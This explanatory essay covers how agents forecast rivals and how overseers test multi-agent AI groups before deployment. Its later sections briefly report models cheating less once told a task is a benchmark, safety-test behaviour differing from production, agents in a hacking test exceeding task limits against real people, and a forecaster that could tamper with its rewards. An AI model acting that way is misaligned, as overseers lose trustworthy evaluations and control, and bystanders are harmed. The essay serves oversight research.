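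Deeper modelling didn't help either. When one agent correctly assumed that its opponent was a LOLA learner, both earned slightly less than two ordinary LOLA agents did. Ordinary LOLA assumes that the other agent is a simple learner, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. According to *COLA* (2022), this mistake leads to "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return, and it can drive the pair away from a stable outcome. *LOQA* (2024) describes several later methods that try to correct the mistake or make learning more stable.

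### Aiming at where learning ends

Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that an agent should aim for the best long-run outcome and disregard what happens on the way there. Their method, FURTHER, infers from other agents' actions how they behave and learn, then maximises the agent's average reward per step over an unlimited future instead of a discounted total.

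One test used a game in which two players want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The opponent was a simple learner that began by choosing Stravinsky. The FURTHER agent kept choosing Bach, earning nothing until the opponent switched to Bach and 2 per round from then on. An earlier method, LILI, which also models the opponent's learning but discounts future rewards, often settled for Stravinsky.

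The difference comes from how heavily each agent discounts future rewards. Suppose an agent can settle for Stravinsky and earn 1 per round, or earn nothing for w rounds until the opponent gives in and then earn 2 per round. With a discount factor of γ, waiting is better only if 2γ^w is greater than 1. The agent should therefore wait at most six rounds if γ is 0.9, and at most 68 if γ is 0.99. An agent that maximises its long-run average should wait however long it takes, but only if the opponent will eventually give in. Raising LILI's γ towards 1 didn't solve the problem, because its learning became unstable.

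In simulated sumo matches between four-legged robots, FURTHER also won 60.6% against LILI and 63.9% against a method that assumes opponents won't change. A version of FURTHER that predicts the average behaviour of nearby agents outperformed LILI in battles between two teams of 25.

FURTHER's objective concerns where learning ends up, so these wins don't show how far ahead it can forecast. An agent could be right about the end point and still wrong about what will happen next month. The theory assumes that behaviour eventually settles into a stable distribution or a repeating cycle, and that agents explore enough for the starting point not to matter. The version Kim and colleagues tested also learns a fixed way of behaving and assumes that behaviour doesn't cycle. Many of the learners described earlier would violate these assumptions. In MIT News' *A far-sighted approach to machine learning*,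 Kim said the team had to "make some assumptions to get it to work in practice". Letting an agent choose how it learns, as well as how it acts, would be more general, but *Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria* (2022) notes that the agent would then have to search through learning processes too.

### Making replies easier to foresee

An agent can behave in ways that make other agents' replies easier to predict, instead of building a better model of them. An agent that plays tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma does this. An opponent that knows the rule can work out that defecting once and then cooperating again brings a total penalty of 0 + 3 = 3 over two rounds, compared with 2 for cooperating throughout. Defecting forever brings a penalty of 2 in nearly every round instead of 1. If the opponent is patient, its best reply is to cooperate, and the agent can forecast that reply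 many rounds ahead without knowing how the opponent thinks.

The rule works only if the opponent recognises it and expects it to last. An agent that re-plans every day may keep changing its behaviour, so others must keep revising their model of it. Those revisions change how they act, which makes the agent's model of them go out of date sooner. A simple rule kept for a month can therefore be better than daily plans that each look slightly more profitable.

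A promise is a weaker basis for planning than a binding commitment. The vending-machine sellers' price agreement was not binding, and relying on it made Opus's forecast worse. A convention that suits everyone, such as driving on the left, lasts longer than an agreement like that. In direct conflict, as in the game of matching pennies, an opponent can exploit a predictable agent.

### Estimating the horizon from inside

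An agent that plans by simulation can also use its simulations to judge how far to trust them. The polyagent method represents each person or vehicle by one persistent software agent, called an avatar, which sends out many simple copies, called ghosts, to explore different possible futures. The ghosts leave markers in a shared simulated environment and respond to one another's markers, so the futures include the effects of interaction.

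Parunak, Brueckner and colleagues, in *Real-Time Agent Characterization and Prediction*, applied this to wargames in which people directed about 50 simulated units in a city. The ghosts started 30 minutes in the past with varied goals and temperaments, such as cowardice or irritability. When they reached the present, the program compared their positions with those of the real units. It bred new ghosts from the best matches and also ran those matches into the future. The program repeated this constantly, so its model of each unit always reflected the unit's recent behaviour.

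The program's median error in forecasting units' positions 15 minutes ahead was smaller than that of military officers, even when the officers were only estimating the units' current positions. The comparison isn't exact, because the program's 1,405 forecasts and the officers' 102 came from different games. The results cover only the present and 15 minutes ahead, so they don't show how far ahead the forecasts would have stopped being useful.

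The same group studied that limit in a simpler model. Looking further ahead helped an agent up to a certain horizon and misled it beyond that, because the simulated paths kept diverging. A single agent could estimate this horizon from local information and adjust how far ahead it looked.

An agent could make such an estimate from how widely the ghosts spread. Suppose it sends out 100 ghosts of a rival that could move to any of four districts, and in the long run the rival spends equal time in each. If 80 ghosts are in the same district after two steps, the forecast is much better than the 25% baseline. If the largest group after ten steps is 27, the forecast is almost no better than the baseline, and the agent should plan less than ten steps ahead.

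Simulated copies of a rival can also agree with each other and still be wrong. If every copy of a rival seller is assumed to keep a price agreement, the simulations will all be wrong if the real seller breaks it. The spread of simulated outcomes reflects only the uncertainty included in the simulation. An agent can detect some of the remaining uncertainty by saving its forecasts and scoring them at each lead time once the outcomes are known. It can then shorten its planning horizon when recent scores fall, though this won't protect it the first time a rival breaks an agreement.

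### Language models as forecasters of other agents

Language-model agents can form expectations about others by reasoning about them in text, without running an explicit simulation. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) studies negotiation between models in a game of conquest, and describes their use of communication over long periods to influence others as "largely unstudied". It also notes that a model's training as a helpful assistant is in tension with the demands of competition, which makes models especially sensitive to prompts and to other agents' behaviour. A model forecasting such an opponent therefore has to predict behaviour that can keep changing, particularly when the two can talk.

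Game results are a poor measure of how well an agent predicts its rivals. A seller can also finish with a high balance because it negotiated cheap supplies or because its rivals made mistakes. In a direct test, each agent would give probabilities for its rival's next, third and tenth moves before every move. Testers would hide these forecasts from the rival and compare their accuracy at each lead time with a baseline that predicts no change. Testers should also check whether the agent acts on its forecasts, since an agent that correctly expects a price cut gains nothing if it orders stock as though prices will hold.

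## What overseers can learn from test runs before deployment

Before deploying a group of agents, an overseer can run the whole group many times in simulation. These runs show the range of possible outcomes and roughly how often each occurs, but not which one will occur in deployment. The simulated stock market, for example, collapsed in 28 of 50 runs. A thousand more runs would have made the estimated probability of collapse more precise, but would not have shown whether the next run would collapse.

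### How many runs are enough

Suppose a harmful outcome, such as a price war, occurs in a fraction p of runs. The chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the overseer needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For rare outcomes, this is close to 3/p.

| Share of runs with the outcome | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
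| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

Measuring how often the outcome occurs takes many more runs. If 3 of 150 runs end in a price war, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%. If none do, it could still be as high as 2%.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends studying rare failures by disturbing the simulation instead of repeating it under normal conditions. Suppose a price agreement collapses in 1% of runs, and half of those collapses start a price war. An overseer would need about 600 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing a price war, but only five if each run began just after a collapse. Those five runs would help estimate how often a collapse leads to a price war, but not how often agreements collapse.

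The formula also requires independent runs. Agents that have interacted share a history, so a group of eight counts as one run. An overseer who tested 19 groups of eight might count 152 observations, but would have only a 32% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in 2% of groups.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether interaction changes agents built on the same model. Eight copies of a Qwen model answered a short personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of discussion about dividing a budget. Their answers shifted more than those of copies that had the same briefings but no discussion. About three quarters of the extra shift also appeared when each copy wrote the same amount in private, and the rest could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that prolonged activity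 changes agents than that interaction does. Overseers still have to count each group, rather than each agent, as one independent observation, because agents in the same group have read the same messages.

### Why test runs can be too much alike

Replicate runs built on one model can all be wrong in the same way, as can an agent's simulated copies of a rival. More runs would then make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

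Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often copies of a model make the same mistakes. Ten agents based on Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation ρ between two agents' errors averaged 0.70. The number of independent forecasters who would provide as much information as N such agents is

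N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which comes to 1.4 for ten agents. It can never exceed 1/ρ, so 40 agents were worth hardly more than ten. The correlation between agents from different model families was 0.40, which would make ten agents worth about 2.2 forecasters. The questions concerned common misconceptions, which may have made the agents' errors more alike than usual.

Using several models helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also share errors, especially if they are large or come from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate a system's diversity.

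Researchers disagree about how similar different models' answers to open-ended questions are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each question from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that the study used answers to unrelated questions as its baseline, and that much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. With a stricter baseline, they still found some similarity, and they found that changing the prompt made answers more diverse.

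An overseer can also vary the other participants in a test run. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) recommends testing agents against diverse participants, including hostile ones. In the vending market, these could include sellers built on different models, sellers that follow fixed rules and a seller designed to break agreements.

### From one agent to a group that learns

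A sensible sequence starts with tests that need few resources and adds one complication at a time, so the overseer can tell which addition changed the result.

| Test | What it adds |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | A baseline for the agent's skill and habits |
| One agent shown other agents' choices | How its behaviour depends on its surroundings |
| The whole group | Effects that build up as agents react to one another |
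| The group with reworded instructions | Sensitivity to details that shouldn't matter |
| Groups of different sizes | Sizes at which behaviour changes abruptly |
| A group that keeps its memories and goes on learning | Changes that appear only after a long time |

The second test matters because an agent that rarely cheats alone may copy a cheat it has seen accepted. The third test can reveal errors that look harmless in a single agent. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer factual questions about each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lowered the share by only about 6% of its previous value, so the loss might have seemed acceptable in a test of a single rewrite.

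Testing several wordings of the same instructions can reveal more than testing one wording repeatedly. Suppose there are 20 equally likely wordings, and only one causes a failure, which occurs in 40% of its runs. The failure rate across all wordings is 2%. If an overseer picks one wording at random and runs it 150 times, there is a 95% chance that the wording is harmless and the failure never appears. Running each wording seven times takes only 140 runs and has a 97% chance of revealing the failure. Varying the wording matters for groups such as the committees whose decisions often changed when researchers reworded a case.

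Tests at several group sizes can show a trend, but they can't rule out a threshold beyond the largest group tested. The overseer should therefore test at least one group as large as the planned deployment. Runs with learning agents should last as long as the period the overseer is asked to approve, because shorter tests can miss behaviour that develops as agents adapt to one another.

Reid and colleagues recommend following simulation with tests in an isolated but realistic environment, then a small pilot, then full deployment with monitoring. They warn that the extra human supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once supervision is reduced.

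### Setting a review date

An overseer can use the forecast horizon measured in these tests to decide how often to check a deployed group. For example, if forecasts of the sellers' balances stay within tolerance for at least 20 days in 95% of test runs, the overseer can start from 20 days. This is safer than starting from the average horizon, which many runs would fail to reach. The overseer then halves the 20 days because the simulation is imperfect, and subtracts three days for collecting data and making changes, which leaves a review every seven days. At each review, the overseer scores the last forecast, makes a new one from the current state and adjusts the interval if the errors were larger or smaller than expected.

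Halving the horizon is a matter of judgement. Reid and colleagues propose a similar safety factor for failure rates, which multiplies the rate seen in simulation to estimate the rate in deployment. With a factor of five, a 1% failure rate in simulation gives an estimate of 5% in deployment. Multiplying a rate of zero still gives zero, so an overseer who has seen no failures in 150 runs should multiply the 2% upper limit instead, which gives 10%.

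A new model, tool or participant requires an immediate review, because it may change the rules the group follows. Reid and colleagues note that after rewording the prompt or adding a tool, "one is effectively testing a different agent".

A finding about one model can also fail to hold for its successor. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Anthropic models that a task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's cheating rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%, but Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. The test was quick and used a single artificial task, but the contrast is large. Four days earlier, another post had reported that models often keep cheating when a test is obvious.

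An overseer may not know that a model has changed. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the DeepSeek groups that interacted ran under a different model name from the groups that didn't, and nobody had recorded the exact versions. An overseer should log the version of every model, along with the prompts, tools and participants, and treat the old forecast as invalid once any of these changes.

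### Whether agents behave the same after release

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes forecasts that the company checked against real use. OpenAI took recent conversations with an older model, removed the older model's reply and had a new model write one instead. It then counted undesirable behaviours, such as lying about using tools, and compared their rates with those after release. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered forecasts for 20 such behaviours in advance.

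Across several releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. This limit fits the 3/p rule, by which it would take about 600,000 messages to be reasonably sure of seeing a behaviour even once at that rate.

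Models are also less likely to recognise these tests as evaluations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests.

The method simulates only one reply at a time, so it doesn't forecast what happens when agents keep reacting to one another. The conversations also come from users of an older model. OpenAI warns that past use may be a poor guide to future use after a new tool, a major product change or a world event.

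Tests can make agents look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), also from OpenAI, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six models had lower success rates in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also named what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked in the same way. In a group, one agent could change how all of them behave by writing to the others about what it thinks a test is for.

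Making tests more realistic can also make them riskier. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a hacking test in which agents had internet access, as real attackers would. In a few runs, the agents went beyond the limits of their task and used that access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring.

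### Do simulated groups forecast real ones?

Hammond and colleagues recommend simulating large groups with smaller models trained to imitate more advanced agents, and using data from real interactions to make the simulations more accurate. They also call for studies of how well such simulations match deployment. They want overseers to monitor the whole network after release, including which agents cluster together and which ones many others depend on.

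Joint tests are difficult because competing developers may not want to share commercially sensitive systems. A 2025 essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents interact with one another's. It proposed neutral environments for such tests.

Later comparisons with real groups give mixed results. *MAS4BE* (2026) simulated about 20,000 merchants at a time. In four test cases, the trajectories simulated with a large language model correlated 10% to 27% better with real ones than those from a rule-based version. The developers still treat the simulation as a planning aid whose results people must review.

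*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) checked simulated organisations against dated records. For a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power, the simulation correctly included Nvidia and Microsoft but had them propose a partnership with each other, when each had actually made its own commitment to the government. The paper also cites a review in which 15 of 35 studies of simulated people relied only on subjective judgements of realism.

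*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that a simulated group can match the overall course of human cooperation even when its members don't behave like the people they represent. Such a simulation might forecast the group's overall level of cooperation under the existing rules, but an overseer couldn't rely on it to predict the effect of a new fine, because that effect depends on how individuals respond.

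None of these three studies forecast how a group of AI agents would behave and then checked the forecast after deployment. Doing so would be the most direct test of whether simulation works for an overseer.

### Chaining short forecasts

A forecast for next year can't be checked for a year, which is a problem for training an AI model to forecast distant events. If training always rewards the model soon after it answers, before the outcome is known, the model may learn to make its distant forecasts sound impressive rather than be accurate.

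*Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a chain of shorter forecasts. In an example about a November election, the model predicts in August what it will answer in September. In September it predicts its October answer, and in October it predicts the election result. Each answer earns a reward for matching the next one, and the October answer earns a reward for matching the result.

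If the model is equally likely to say 70% or 30% next month, its best forecast today is 50%. More generally, if X is the final outcome and E stands for an average over what might happen,

E[E(X | next month's information) | today's information] = E(X | today's information).

Chaining gives the model an incentive to predict accurately but adds no information about the future, so the best chained forecast is the same as the best direct forecast. If small differences make a market's winner unpredictable after three months, a perfect chain would correctly give each seller its baseline chance of winning. Chaining can extend the forecast horizon only if the model could already predict further ahead but was not using that ability.

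Errors can also build up along the chain. If every answer is two percentage points more optimistic than the one it predicts, a chain of five is ten points too optimistic. Training on the gap at each step should reduce this bias, though Arun notes that under some scoring rules the bias could grow exponentially before training corrects it.

The method also requires a reliable final result. If the model or its successors can tamper with the measurement or take control of the rewards, forecasting accurately may no longer be the best strategy. The model must also believe that it will receive the promised rewards. Finally, its forecasts mustn't have much effect on the outcome, which is hard to ensure if the model also acts as an agent between forecasts. In Arun's example, several AI companies read a forecast that their competitors will speed up development, so they all speed up and make the forecast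 true.

Arun reports no experiments. A simulated market would be a good first experiment, because a simulated year can pass quickly and the overseer can see the final balances.

### Limits in place of forecasts

An overseer who can quickly stop a group of agents and undo the damage may not need to predict the harm. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and high-speed trading programs contributed. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers that automatically halt trading when prices move too sharply. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI agents, including forced pauses, a return to earlier strategies, limits on the number of agents or the size of their learning updates, and tools for undoing actions.

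This objection is largely right where harm is reversible. If an overseer needs one day to notice a problem and two to reverse it, a three-day forecast is enough, even if the agents will trade for a year. Noticing and reversing problems sooner is often easier than predicting further ahead.

Limits also have drawbacks. A pause stops useful work too, slower updates delay repairs, and a smaller group may achieve less. A company may lose business if it accepts limits and its competitors don't. Hammond and colleagues add that restrictions are hard to enforce because laws differ between countries, and that open-source agents may be impossible to control after their release.

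Setting a limit also requires some prediction. Suppose that in harmless test runs, prices move by more than 5% on one day in 20 and by more than 15% on one day in 1,000. A circuit breaker set at 5% would halt a healthy market about every three weeks. One set at 15% would halt it about once in three years, but would allow more damage before it stopped a real crash. Replicate runs are well suited to this choice because they show how often large moves occur, and the overseer doesn't need to know when the next one will come.

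Overseers can also use forecasts to decide where agents should be allowed to work. In *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue for predicting whether a system will succeed safely in given conditions, instead of predicting its every action. They imagine six self-driving systems that each succeed 62.5% of the time overall. If one fails mainly in fog, its operator can keep it off foggy roads, but no such rule will help with one that fails for no identifiable reason.

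Some actions, such as revealing a secret, can't be undone. An overseer could require an agent to get approval before taking them, but the overseer would then have to forecast the consequences of each one, and the agent would have to wait for a person each time.
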